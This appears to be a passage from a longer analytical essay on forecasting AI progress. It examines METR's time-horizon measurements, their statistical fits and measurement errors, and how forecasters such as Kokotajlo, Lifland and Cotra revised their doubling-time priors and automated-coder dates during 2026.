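The series comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a human expert needs. The horizon measures the difficulty of the work, so a model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task in much less than two hours.

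METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR has a suite of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score automatically. It pays skilled professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. Where it has no reliable human time, it uses an expert's estimate. Each AI model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

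P(success) = 1/(1 + e^(−β(ln H − ln t))).

Here t is the human time for the task and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The probability of success is one half when t equals H, so H is the 50% horizon. The same curve gives an 80% horizon of H × (1/4)^(1/β), which is always shorter. METR then plots ln H against each model's release date and fits a straight line, whose slope is the growth rate g.

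A 50% success rate depends more on which tasks a model can do than on chance. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### From seven months to four

METR's first dataset, from March 2025, showed that AI time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026), which enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and doubled the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more. The last two columns convert METR's figures.

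| Models released | Task suite | Doubling time (95% interval) | g | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 1.0 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 1.29 | 0.11 |
| Since 2023 | 1.0 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 1.53 | 0.19 |
| Since 2023 | 1.1 | 131 days (107 to 161) | 1.94 | 0.20 |
| Since 2024 | 1.0 | 109 days | 2.32 | – |
| Since 2024 | 1.1 | 89 days | 2.86 | – |

The "four months" that people now often quote is the 131-day figure, which starts in 2023. Since 2024 the doubling time has been closer to three months. (METR still rounds 196 days up to seven months.)

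Some of the speedup comes from the new tasks. For the period since 2023, changing the task suite raised g by 0.41, about twice the standard error. The time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which steepens the line. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It also measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the others.

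By spring, models were nearly too capable for METR's task suite to measure. On May 8, 2026, METR added the last point to its old plot, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came on November 20 and gave results from a new set of evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Models did worse on work that called for judgment. For example, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

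### Updating a seven-month prior

Suppose a forecaster in January 2026 has a normal prior centred on a seven-month doubling time, or g₀ = 1.19. If she trusts the published interval for the long trend, her τ is about 0.1. If she thinks the rate could easily have changed, she might use 0.4, which puts two-thirds of the probability between 5 and 11 months. She updates on the Time Horizon 1.1 trend since 2023.

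METR's interval covers how much the estimate would vary with a different set of tasks, but not how much progress varies randomly from year to year. The rows marked "plus permanent shocks" therefore add the random walk's error, with K = 0.4 over the 2.7 years between the first and last models. The last column is an illustrative extrapolation from Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025 with a horizon of 5.3 hours.

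| Error in the data | s | τ | Weight on data | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior alone | – | – | 0 | 7.0 months | 20 hours |
| Published | 0.20 | 0.1 | 20% | 6.2 months | 23 hours |
| Published | 0.20 | 0.4 | 80% | 4.7 months | 38 hours |
| Plus permanent shocks | 0.32 | 0.1 | 9% | 6.6 months | 21 hours |
| Plus permanent shocks | 0.32 | 0.4 | 61% | 5.0 months | 33 hours |
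| Data alone | – | – | 100% | 4.3 months | 45 hours |

This update counts some evidence twice, because the seven-month trend already includes models from 2023 to early 2025. Using only later models would avoid this. Kwa (2026), in METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, reports that horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the first paper, doubling every 3.5 months. Nine months is very little data, so s might be around 0.6. The wide prior then gives a doubling time of 5.3 months and the narrow one 6.8. In either version, a few more years at the recent pace would make the two priors give similar estimates.

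### A forecast overtaken within weeks

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made a real forecast of this kind on January 14, 2026. She explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that the long-run trend implied a horizon somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. Because growth might recently have sped up, she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. Her median implies a doubling time of about six months, close to the result for the narrow prior.

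METR then measured the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Anthropic had released the model two and a half months after Opus 4.5. By March 5, Cotra thought her forecast was much too conservative. She guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

The measurement alone doesn't justify such a large revision. Its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is a standard deviation of 0.64 in natural logarithms, compared with about 0.58 for her end-of-year forecast. At the growth rate implied by her median, the horizon in February would have been about 7 hours, and the measured 12 hours was less than one standard deviation of measurement error above that. Two models released so close together also provide almost no evidence about the growth rate.

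If she had taken the 12 hours at face value and kept the old growth rate, her median would have been about 41 hours. To reach 100 hours, she also had to assume that horizons would double every three and a half months for the rest of the year.

Most of the revision came from other evidence. Of 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once. AI agents had also written a browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. Cotra also argued that people can't usefully split up a one-hour debugging job, but a year-long project usually breaks into pieces that take weeks. If so, AI agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might manage much larger projects by dividing them up, and measured horizons would grow faster than exponentially. Cotra based this argument about the trend's shape on how people work rather than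 on the time-horizon data.

### Four shapes that fit the same data

In February 2026, Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, tested how much the data reveal about the shape. The analysis uses item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who answer questions of unequal difficulty. Each AI model has an ability A, and each task has a difficulty D and a discrimination r, which measures how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones:

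P(success) = 1/(1 + e^(−r(A − D))).

Human time now predicts difficulty without determining it:

D = c + k·ln t + e,

where c and k are constants and e is a random departure for each task. These departures are large. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as a typical task 4.7 times as long.

Ability in turn depends on release date, plus a random term for each model, because models released on the same day differ in ability. Moss tried four curves for how ability changes with release date. A straight line means that horizons grow exponentially. A quadratic makes growth accelerate, a power law allows it to speed up or slow down, and a saturating curve levels off. Moss estimated everything together, so the forecast dates include the uncertainty about the tasks and models.

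| Ability over time | One-month horizon: mean (95% interval) | 125-year horizon: mean (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
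| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

(The 125-year horizon is a threshold from a forecast of automated coding. Moss's dates appear to count months and years around the clock. METR counts a month as 167 working hours, which would bring the straight-line dates forward by about nine months.)

If growth is exponential, the estimated doubling time is 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1. But the data hardly distinguish between the four trend shapes. All four give nearly identical errors in predicted success rates, and their scores for predicting held-out data differ by at most about six points. Six points would mean odds of 400 to 1 if the scores were exact log probabilities of new data, so Moss's view that the fits are equally good holds only if the scores' sampling error is large compared with the gap.

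If the shapes fit the data equally well, Bayes' rule leaves their prior weights unchanged. For example, one forecaster might give 70% to the straight line and 10% each to the power law, the quadratic and saturation, while another gives 10% to the straight line, 40% each to the power law and the quadratic, and 10% to saturation. If we treat Moss's intervals as roughly normal, the first forecaster should put about 16% on a 125-year horizon before 2031 and the second about 63%, even though they have seen the same data and may agree exactly on the current doubling time.

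Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date. The posterior for that date was practically the same as the prior.

More data would eventually separate the shapes, but slowly, so a prior on shape can still matter after the data have largely settled the slope. Calculating back from Moss's mean dates gives a horizon at the end of 2026 of about 28 hours for the straight line and about 60 hours for the quadratic. If a new model's horizon were measured with as much error as that of Opus 4.6, the result would typically change the odds between these two shapes by only a factor of about two. Both values are also well above 16 hours, so the old suite could not have measured them reliably.

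### A break instead of a curve

Acceleration need not be smooth. Moss had wanted to try a model with two straight lines joined at a break, and a reader of the post later fitted one. The best-fitting break was in early 2024, and the slope after it was almost eight times as steep as the slope before. When the reader weighted the two models to get the best combined predictions, the broken line received 64% and the single line 36%. The reader called this a lean toward the broken line, since the two models fitted almost equally well.

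A quadratic implies that growth will keep speeding up, whereas a broken line implies that the growth rate changed once and growth has been exponential since. If the trend did break, METR's series since 2024 looks like the relevant history, and the earlier years add little. But the rate may change again, as it did for hard drives.

*METR Time Horizons*, a post responding to the January update, attributes the faster pace since 2024 to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts. Developers could expand this training quickly while it used only a small share of their computing power. The post predicts that progress will slow once that share becomes sizable, probably in 2026 or 2027. At a doubling every 89 days, horizons would grow a thousandfold in about two and a half years. If the doubling time returned to seven months, the same growth would take almost six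 years.

### How far to trust the likelihood

All these calculations assume that a horizon is measured with a known error. Barry (2026), in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, checked how much the estimates depend on choices in the analysis. The choice of tasks matters most, often changing a horizon by a factor of two in either direction. METR's intervals already include that uncertainty, but they leave out several other sources of uncertainty.

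The estimate for Opus 4.6, the best-performing model at the time, was the most sensitive because it was closest to the upper end of the task suite, which has no task longer than 30 hours. Barry found that this estimate of 12 hours depended partly on very short tasks. Models sometimes fail tasks that should be trivial, which flattens the fitted logistic curve and lengthens the 50% horizon. When Barry counted every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. Using only METR's private tasks reduced it to about 7 hours.

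Errors in the human times probably also make the longest tasks look longer than they are, because a task is more likely to look very long if its length has been overestimated. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. To estimate the effect of these errors, Barry added extra noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This reduced the horizon of Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 38 minutes, though Barry could not rule out any correction from zero to 60%.

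A correction of that size hardly affects the slope. For example, lowering only the latest horizon by 36% would lengthen a 4.3-month doubling time, measured between the endpoints since 2023, to 4.7 months. The correction matters more for the shape of the trend. Barry found that this noise made little difference to the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5, so correcting for it lowers the end of the curve and leaves the rest mostly unchanged. Some of the apparent acceleration could therefore be measurement error.

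*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about the slope. It included the uncertainty in human times and the failed human attempts that METR leaves out, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were less stable. Counting failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3. A shift that affects every model equally doesn't change the slope, but an error that grows with task length would, for instance if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. ErnestScribbler could not test for this with the public data.

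### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's logistic curve assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) dropped this assumption. Using data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models, they replaced the straight line between log human time and difficulty with a flexible curve that could bend but never fall. The fitted curve was close to straight except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat, so a two-minute task and a half-hour task were almost equally hard for AI.

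Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian's curve predicted held-out results better than METR's approach. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the pair's horizon estimates for these models fall outside METR's 95% intervals.

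The flat stretch is not a good explanation for the acceleration in 2024, even though models were passing through it at about that time. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted their estimates of ability directly, after rescaling, the estimates matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's plot therefore seems to track ability well, even where its values are poor estimates of the horizon in minutes. If so, the trend that forecasters extrapolate is closer to a trend in ability.

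The finding is more troubling for long forecasts, because difficulty may not keep rising in a straight line beyond 30 hours. If month-long tasks are barely harder for AI than week-long ones, as Cotra's argument about dividing up projects suggests, horizons could grow very quickly while ability grows steadily. If very long tasks need some skill that short ones don't, horizons could stall. A forecaster's prior on the shape of the trend therefore has to cover both how ability changes over time and how difficulty changes with task length. Better data on tasks under 30 hours would not show how difficulty changes beyond that length.

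Nguyen and Fithian also found that repeated attempts carry less information than they seem to. If attempts were independent given METR's fitted success rates, a model's attempts at a task would all succeed or all fail about 60% of the time, but this happened 83% of the time. A likelihood that counts every attempt as separate evidence will be too narrow and make the differences between trend shapes look more significant than they are.

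### Reasons to prefer one shape

METR fits an exponential for practical reasons. For models released between 2019 and March 2025, an exponential fitted the data much better than a linear trend, in which horizons grow by the same number of minutes each year, or a hyperbolic one, which reaches infinity on a finite date. METR also rejects a logistic curve because it has seen no slowdown. The early part of a logistic curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling.

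These are good reasons to use an exponential to describe the past, but weaker reasons to assign it a high probability for the future. The comparison ends before the fastest growth, and rejecting a hyperbola, which is an extreme form of acceleration, doesn't rule out milder forms. A METR researcher who replied to Moss expected the data going back to 2019 to count against the more curved shapes, leaving an exponential and a slightly accelerating power law. When Moss added the older models, the curves' scores differed by at most about three points, and every smooth curve fit poorly at the same kink.

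Kwa, a main author of METR's original paper, accepts that there is a good argument for eventual acceleration. An AI system that could do everything a person can could do tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite, and an exponential never reaches infinity. But the argument doesn't establish when the acceleration will happen or how sharp it will be, and Kwa says there is little data on that either.

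Evidence from outside the series may help more. Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, discusses a METR investigation which found that capabilities at Anthropic improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. METR measured this on an internal version of Epoch AI's capability index. It attributed most of the continuing speedup to AI doing AI research, but redacted much of the supporting evidence. If horizons rise in proportion to that index, a doubling of the pace is hard to reconcile with a single exponential. It is also more than the quadratic predicts, which is a speedup of only about a quarter in a year, working back from Moss's dates. The result looks more like another break, or like the feedback that Cotra expects, in which better AI speeds up the research that produces it.

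Data on AI in everyday use, however, suggest slower growth. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's plot with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If both kinds of horizon doubled every 4.3 months, a 33-fold gap would delay any given milestone by about 22 months. But Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October, so the delay would lengthen. Four months is a very short record, but a forecaster who cares about real research projects should still put more weight on slow growth than METR's plot alone would suggest, and keep a separate prior for tasks that a program can score.

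## The AI Futures Model and the effect on forecast dates

To turn a growth rate into a date, a forecaster needs the present level, the milestone level, and the number of doublings between them. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. To reach a working year, about 2,000 hours, the horizon must double 7.4 more times. At four months per doubling, this takes 30 months, so the date is the summer of 2028. At seven months, it takes 52 months, so the date is the middle of 2030. Each extra month of doubling time delays the date by 7.4 months.

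The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, uses the same arithmetic inside a much larger model. Its members wrote *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI overtakes human experts in 2027. Two of them, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, publish their inputs and have revised them twice in 2026. Their revisions show how a belief about growth rates affects a real forecast.

### From a growth rate to a date

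If n is the number of doublings needed and D the doubling time, the wait is

W = n·D = 0.693n/g.

If the forecaster's distribution for the doubling time D is lognormal, the wait W is lognormal too, because ln W = ln n + ln D. Both have the same standard deviation on the logarithmic scale. The median wait is n times the median doubling time, and the mean wait is only slightly longer than the median.

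If g instead has a normal distribution, the wait W has no finite mean, even if the forecaster rules out negative growth. W depends on 1/g, so growth rates near zero give enormous waits, and a normal distribution always gives those rates some probability. For large w, the probability density of the wait falls only as 1/w². The mean is the integral of w times this density, and it diverges because the product falls only as 1/w.

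The table illustrates this for the 7.4 doublings above. Both distributions have a median doubling time of 5.5 months. The lognormal has a standard deviation of 0.4 on the logarithmic scale, and the normal has a standard deviation of 40% of its mean.

| Distribution | Median wait | Mean wait | Chance of more than 10 years | More than 20 years | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal doubling time | 3.4 years | 3.7 years | 0.3% | under 0.001% | 0 |
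| Normal growth rate | 3.4 years | infinite | 4.9% | 1.9% | 0.6% |

If the forecaster simulated the normal version and averaged the positive waits, the average would depend mostly on the few draws closest to zero and would change from run to run. The median and other percentiles would be stable, so she should report those.

Published forecasts can have even longer tails. In December 2025, Lifland's 10th percentile, median and 90th percentile for the automation of coding were mid-2027, mid-2032 and 2085, or waits of about 1.5, 6.5 and 59 years. The 90th percentile wait is nine times the median, while the 10th is about a quarter of it, so the tail is longer than a lognormal's. The tail has to cover the possibility that the trend stops, as well as uncertainty about its slope.

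### What the model does with the doubling time

The model's main milestone before full research automation is the automated coder, an AI that could replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff. As *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) and its comments explain, the model dates this milestone in three steps:

1. It converts METR's trend from calendar time into effective compute, the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency.
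2. It extends that trend until the 80% time horizon reaches the length that the forecaster thinks an automated coder needs. This gives the effective compute required.
3. It projects when a leading company will have that much effective compute. Growth slows as investment and hiring slow, and speeds up as AI takes over more of the research.

The "present doubling time" input sets the trend's initial slope. Kokotajlo and Lifland run the model many times, drawing the uncertain inputs from distributions. In December 2025, both used a median of 5.5 months for the present doubling time. Kokotajlo knew that horizons had recently been doubling about every four months, but he attributed this mainly to the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning and expected growth to fall back towards its long-run average once that expansion slowed.

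Another input sets the shape of the trend. Each doubling takes a fixed fraction f of the effective compute that the previous one took, measured in orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows at a constant rate and the next doubling takes time D, n doublings take

D(1 − fⁿ)/(1 − f).

When f is below 1, even infinitely many doublings take a finite time, D/(1 − f). The next table shows an example starting from 12 hours with a four-month doubling time.

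| Time for each doubling, relative to the last | One working year | 125 working years | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30 months | 57 months | never |
| 99% | 29 months | 54 months | 33 years |
| 95% | 25 months | 42 months | 6.7 years |
| 90% | 22 months | 31 months | 3.3 years |

The required horizon affects the forecast date much less if doublings get faster. Raising it from one working year to 125 adds 27 months at a constant doubling time, but only about ten months if each doubling takes 90% as long as the last.

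The present doubling time also matters less. In December, Kokotajlo tried a purely exponential trend with his other inputs unchanged, and the forecast date for the automated coder moved five years later, to 2034. Shortening the doubling time by a month and a half, to about four months, then moved the date about four years earlier, to 2030. The change had this much effect under the exponential trend partly because later doublings fall in a period when compute grows more slowly in the model.

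### The April 2026 revision

Three months later, Kokotajlo cut his median doubling time to 4 months and Lifland cut his to 4.5. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives three reasons: METR's new task suite showed a faster trend, new models had continued the fast growth seen since 2024, and the two had analysed the existing data further. Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. (The December post puts the earlier medians slightly later, at 2030 and mid-2032.)

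In addition to the change in doubling time, Kokotajlo reduced the required 80% horizon from three years to one because he was so impressed by Opus 4.6. The two also raised their estimate of how much AI already speeds up coding. Outside the model, annualised revenue from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had passed $2.5 billion nine months after its release.

A reader asked why the two forecasters still disagreed. In a reply published by the AI Futures Project, Lifland started from Kokotajlo's median inputs and changed them to his own one at a time:

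| Change | Automated coder | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's median inputs | June 2028 | – |
| Doubling time of 4.5 months instead of 4 | October 2028 | 4 months |
| Required horizon of 125 years instead of 1 | December 2029 | 14 months |

After these two changes, the date was almost the same as with Lifland's own median inputs, which give November 2029. The first delay is close to proportional, since lengthening a 26-month wait by an eighth adds a little over three months. The second delay comes from a 125-fold increase, or seven doublings, which would take 31 months at a constant 4.5 months each. In the model, they take less than half that time because later doublings are easier and AI is speeding up research by then.

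Lifland was explaining the gap between two people's forecasts, but his figures also allow a rough estimate of why Kokotajlo's date moved between December and April. If each half-month cut in doubling time moves the date about four months earlier, the cut from 5.5 to 4 months accounts for roughly a year. Reducing the required horizon threefold removes 1.6 doublings, which might move the date another three months or so. Together these explain most of the roughly year-and-a-half shift.

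### Shrinkage without a stated prior

Lifland says his doubling time is longer than Kokotajlo's because he gives a bit more weight to "a reversion to something in between the current trend and older, slower trend." This is informal shrinkage, with the amount chosen by judgment.

With a stated prior, it is possible to calculate how much weight each forecaster gave the recent data. Suppose the prior median is METR's original seven months, and the averaging is on the logarithmic scale. The implied weight on the data is then

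w = ln(7/D)/ln(7/D_recent),

where D is the forecaster's median and D_recent the doubling time in the recent data. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the doubling time during 2025 at roughly 3.5 months. METR's own figures for the period since 2024 are 3.6 months with the old task suite and 2.9 with the new one.

| Forecast | Median doubling time | Weight if the data show 3.5 months | Weight using METR's trend since 2024 |
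|---|---|---|---|
| Both, December 2025 | 5.5 months | 35% | 36% (old suite) |
| Lifland, April 2026 | 4.5 months | 64% | 51% (new suite) |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | 4 months | 81% | 64% (new suite) |

If the prior stayed the same and the data showed 3.5 months throughout, the data would have to become more than three times as precise to explain the increase from 35% to 64%, and almost eight times as precise to explain an increase to 81%. A few more models could not add that much precision. The new task suite explains part of the change because it made the measured trend steeper. The two may also have become less confident in the old trend, which is a reasonable response to a prior-data conflict, but they did not publish a separate prior that would show this.

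The single input also combines two beliefs. A forecaster might think that the recent trend is a noisy measurement and that the true doubling time is already longer than 3.5 months. Or she might trust the measurement but expect growth to slow later, as Kokotajlo argued in December. Over a short period, the two beliefs can give the same answer. Suppose g really corresponds to 3.5 months today, and 80% of its distance from the seven-month rate remains after each year. The average over the next three years then corresponds to a doubling time of 4.2 months, which is between the two April medians. Over ten years, it corresponds to 5.2 months. A forecaster who expects growth to slow should therefore enter the current rate and model the slowdown separately, especially for distant milestones.

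### Coding uplift and revenue

In August 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and a third colleague stopped relying on time horizons alone. They did not know what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagreed widely about the shape of the trend. They added two other ways to estimate the effective compute an automated coder would require, one using coding uplift and the other revenue, and gave most weight to uplift. Their forecast dates became slightly earlier.

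Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no benefit, so the simplest version of the new method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift is now 2×, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20×. On these estimates, uplift minus 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

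The main evidence for the doubling time comes from surveys of Anthropic's employees. Their reported uplift rose from 1.25× to 4× in seven months, so uplift minus 1 rose twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The last survey followed Claude Mythos Preview, which was well above Anthropic's usual trend in capabilities. Correcting for this lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months because he partly deferred to other researchers, including Lifland, who felt that uplift was growing more slowly.

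His choice of five months is another precision-weighted average without a stated prior. If his prior median was seven months, he gave the survey figure 49% of the weight. The weight would be 34% with a prior median of six months and 66% with ten months. So he could have chosen five months whether he mostly distrusted the surveys or mostly believed them.

The survey trend deserves some distrust. Employees of an AI company may overestimate how much AI helps them, as the forecasters acknowledge, though they add that a constant bias would still leave more than three doublings in under a year. But subtracting 1 from the uplift makes the trend very sensitive to small errors in the first survey. If the true uplift at the start had been 1.5× instead of 1.25×, the corrected doubling time would be 4.9 months, almost exactly Kokotajlo's figure.

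The present level is also uncertain. In one study, METR found an uplift of only 1.04× to 1.2×, but thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. The next table shows how the starting level and the doubling time affect the wait for an uplift of 20×.

| Uplift today | Doublings needed | 3.5 months each | 5 months each | 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
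| 1.2× | 6.6 | 23 months | 33 months | 46 months |
| 2× | 4.2 | 15 months | 21 months | 30 months |
| 4× | 2.7 | 9 months | 13 months | 19 months |

The choice of target affects the forecast much less than it did with time horizons. The full model's median for the uplift at an automated coder is 32× instead of 20×, which adds only 0.7 doublings, while Lifland and Kokotajlo's estimates of the required horizon differed by seven doublings. The new method leaves less uncertainty about the level the trend has to reach, but more about its current level. Better studies could measure the current uplift, whereas nobody can yet observe what time horizon will be enough.

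The revenue method involves similar shrinkage. Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the forecasters expected a slowdown and used a median of fivefold to sevenfold growth a year.

Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident when he noticed that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. He had chosen the inputs without calculating the dates first, but his views about AI progress influenced all the inputs, so the agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts would be. The forecasters say that they may have unconsciously favoured inputs that confirmed their existing views, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before he chose his inputs.

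### Judgment and the shape of the trend

Kokotajlo and Lifland say that many of the model's inputs are intuitive guesses. They argue that a forecaster without a model makes the same guesses without writing them down, and that anyone who disagrees can change the inputs on their website. This is a good defence of having a model, but it doesn't help a reader tell whether a forecaster has counted some evidence twice. For instance, the three reasons for the faster doubling time in April overlap, because the new models' horizons were also part of the data that Kokotajlo and Lifland analysed further.

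Lifland was more careful with the shape of the trend. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), he describes estimating how hard it would be for AI to progress between various horizons, without looking at what these estimates implied for the model, and then choosing the value of f that best matched them. His intuition was that going from a 100-year task to a 500-year task requires few new skills, because an AI that can do the first can already plan and correct its mistakes over long periods, while going from one minute to five may require many separate skills. He also gave some weight to fitting past data, but was uneasy about this because his belief in eventual acceleration did not depend much on those data.

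He now gives 90% probability to faster-than-exponential growth, up from 45% in the model published alongside *AI 2027*. This belief has a large effect on the forecast. Kwa points out in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that changing f alone could move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. By comparison, a half-month difference in doubling time moves Lifland's forecast by only four months. Kwa thinks time horizons are too poorly defined for estimating f and expects direct measures, such as uplift, to give much narrower ranges.

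A commenter on the December post objected that the reasoning that horizons must eventually become infinite concerns how horizons rise with effective compute, and does not by itself show that an automated coder needs less compute. If horizons grow faster than exponentially, perhaps an automated coder will just have a longer horizon than expected when it arrives. One of the forecasters replied that a very long horizon would be direct evidence that a model was an automated coder. That seems right for a horizon measured on realistic work, but less so for one measured on tasks that a program can score.

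Kwa's own model has 8 inputs instead of 33, does not use time horizons, and assumes no faster-than-exponential growth in capability. Its median date for automating 99% of AI research and development is 2032. Kwa describes the inputs as educated guesses and spent about 15 hours on the work, so the model depends on judgment at least as much. Still, it shows that dates in the early 2030s don't require accelerating growth in time horizons. A member of the AI Futures team doubted that uplift would give much narrower ranges and thought Kwa's model was too confident about automation before 2040. Six months later, the team made uplift its preferred method.

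### If horizons follow compute

Extrapolating a doubling time also assumes that whatever drives the trend will keep growing. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, ask what would happen if compute growth slowed. They assume that the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A, and that efficiency improves through experiments:

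dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·E^λ.

Here E is the compute used for experiments, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that efficiency grows at a rate proportional to E^λ/A^β. This rate can stay constant only if A^β and E^λ grow equally fast, so the growth rate of A must be λ/β times that of E. If training and experimental compute both grow at rate g_C, and a 1% increase in A × C lengthens the horizon by γ%, then

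g_Y = γ(1 + λ/β)·g_C.

The growth rate of time horizons is therefore proportional to the growth rate of compute, and halving one halves the other.

Whitfill and colleagues combined this with OpenAI's own projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. A one-month horizon at 50% success then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, the delay is seven years. Longer horizons and higher success rates are delayed more because more of the progress happens after the slowdown.

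A slowdown also increases the effect of the prior. Suppose compute growth halves at the end of 2028. With a four-month doubling time, the horizon has already passed 2,000 hours by then, so the date does not change. With a seven-month doubling time, 2.5 doublings remain, and each takes 14 months instead of seven, which moves the date from mid-2030 to late 2031. The gap between the two forecasts grows from 22 months to about 39.

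The evidence that horizons depend on compute in this way is limited. Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. In each family, the logarithm of the horizon rose roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute, although it levelled off somewhat for the largest models. This comparison tests the effect of training compute with the algorithms held fixed, but not whether algorithmic progress would slow if companies had less compute for experiments. Historical data can't be used to answer that question either, because compute and horizons both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025. Lafond and colleagues had the same difficulty separating the effect of production from that of time.

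Commenters on the December post debated this problem. One argued that a straight line against calendar time would forecast better until AI greatly sped up research or investment stopped, and pointed out that Moore's law fits slightly better against time than against cumulative investment. Another replied by citing Nagy and colleagues' result in favour of Wright's law. Kokotajlo asked why a moderate change in investment would not bend a trend that a massive change would break.

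The AI Futures Model already includes slower growth in compute and researchers, which is why Lifland plots horizons against effective compute instead of dates. The compute-slowdown model differs mainly in treating experiments as the only input to algorithmic progress, so automating researchers' work does not speed that progress up. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out an acceleration driven by software alone. Their dates are best read as a forecast for a world in which a shortage of compute holds back research, whether people or AI do it. Horizons have also doubled roughly twice as fast since 2024, which is awkward for their model because Epoch AI's estimate of growth in training compute has stayed near 5× a year. Unless growth in total research compute sped up much more, the ratio of horizon growth to compute growth has changed.

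### Were the priors too slow?

If forecasters have been giving too much weight to old trends, we would expect their predictions to have been too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts from the previous 18 months and found that most were too low. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

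In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. By September 2026, it had scored 94%. Two of his five formal forecasts were much too slow, with results outside his intervals. He blames his earlier errors largely on uncertainty about whether the faster trend since 2024 would continue. He often forecast progress about halfway between the old trend and the new one, but it followed the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise, treating a gain from 2% to 4% as much smaller than one from 10% to 20%.

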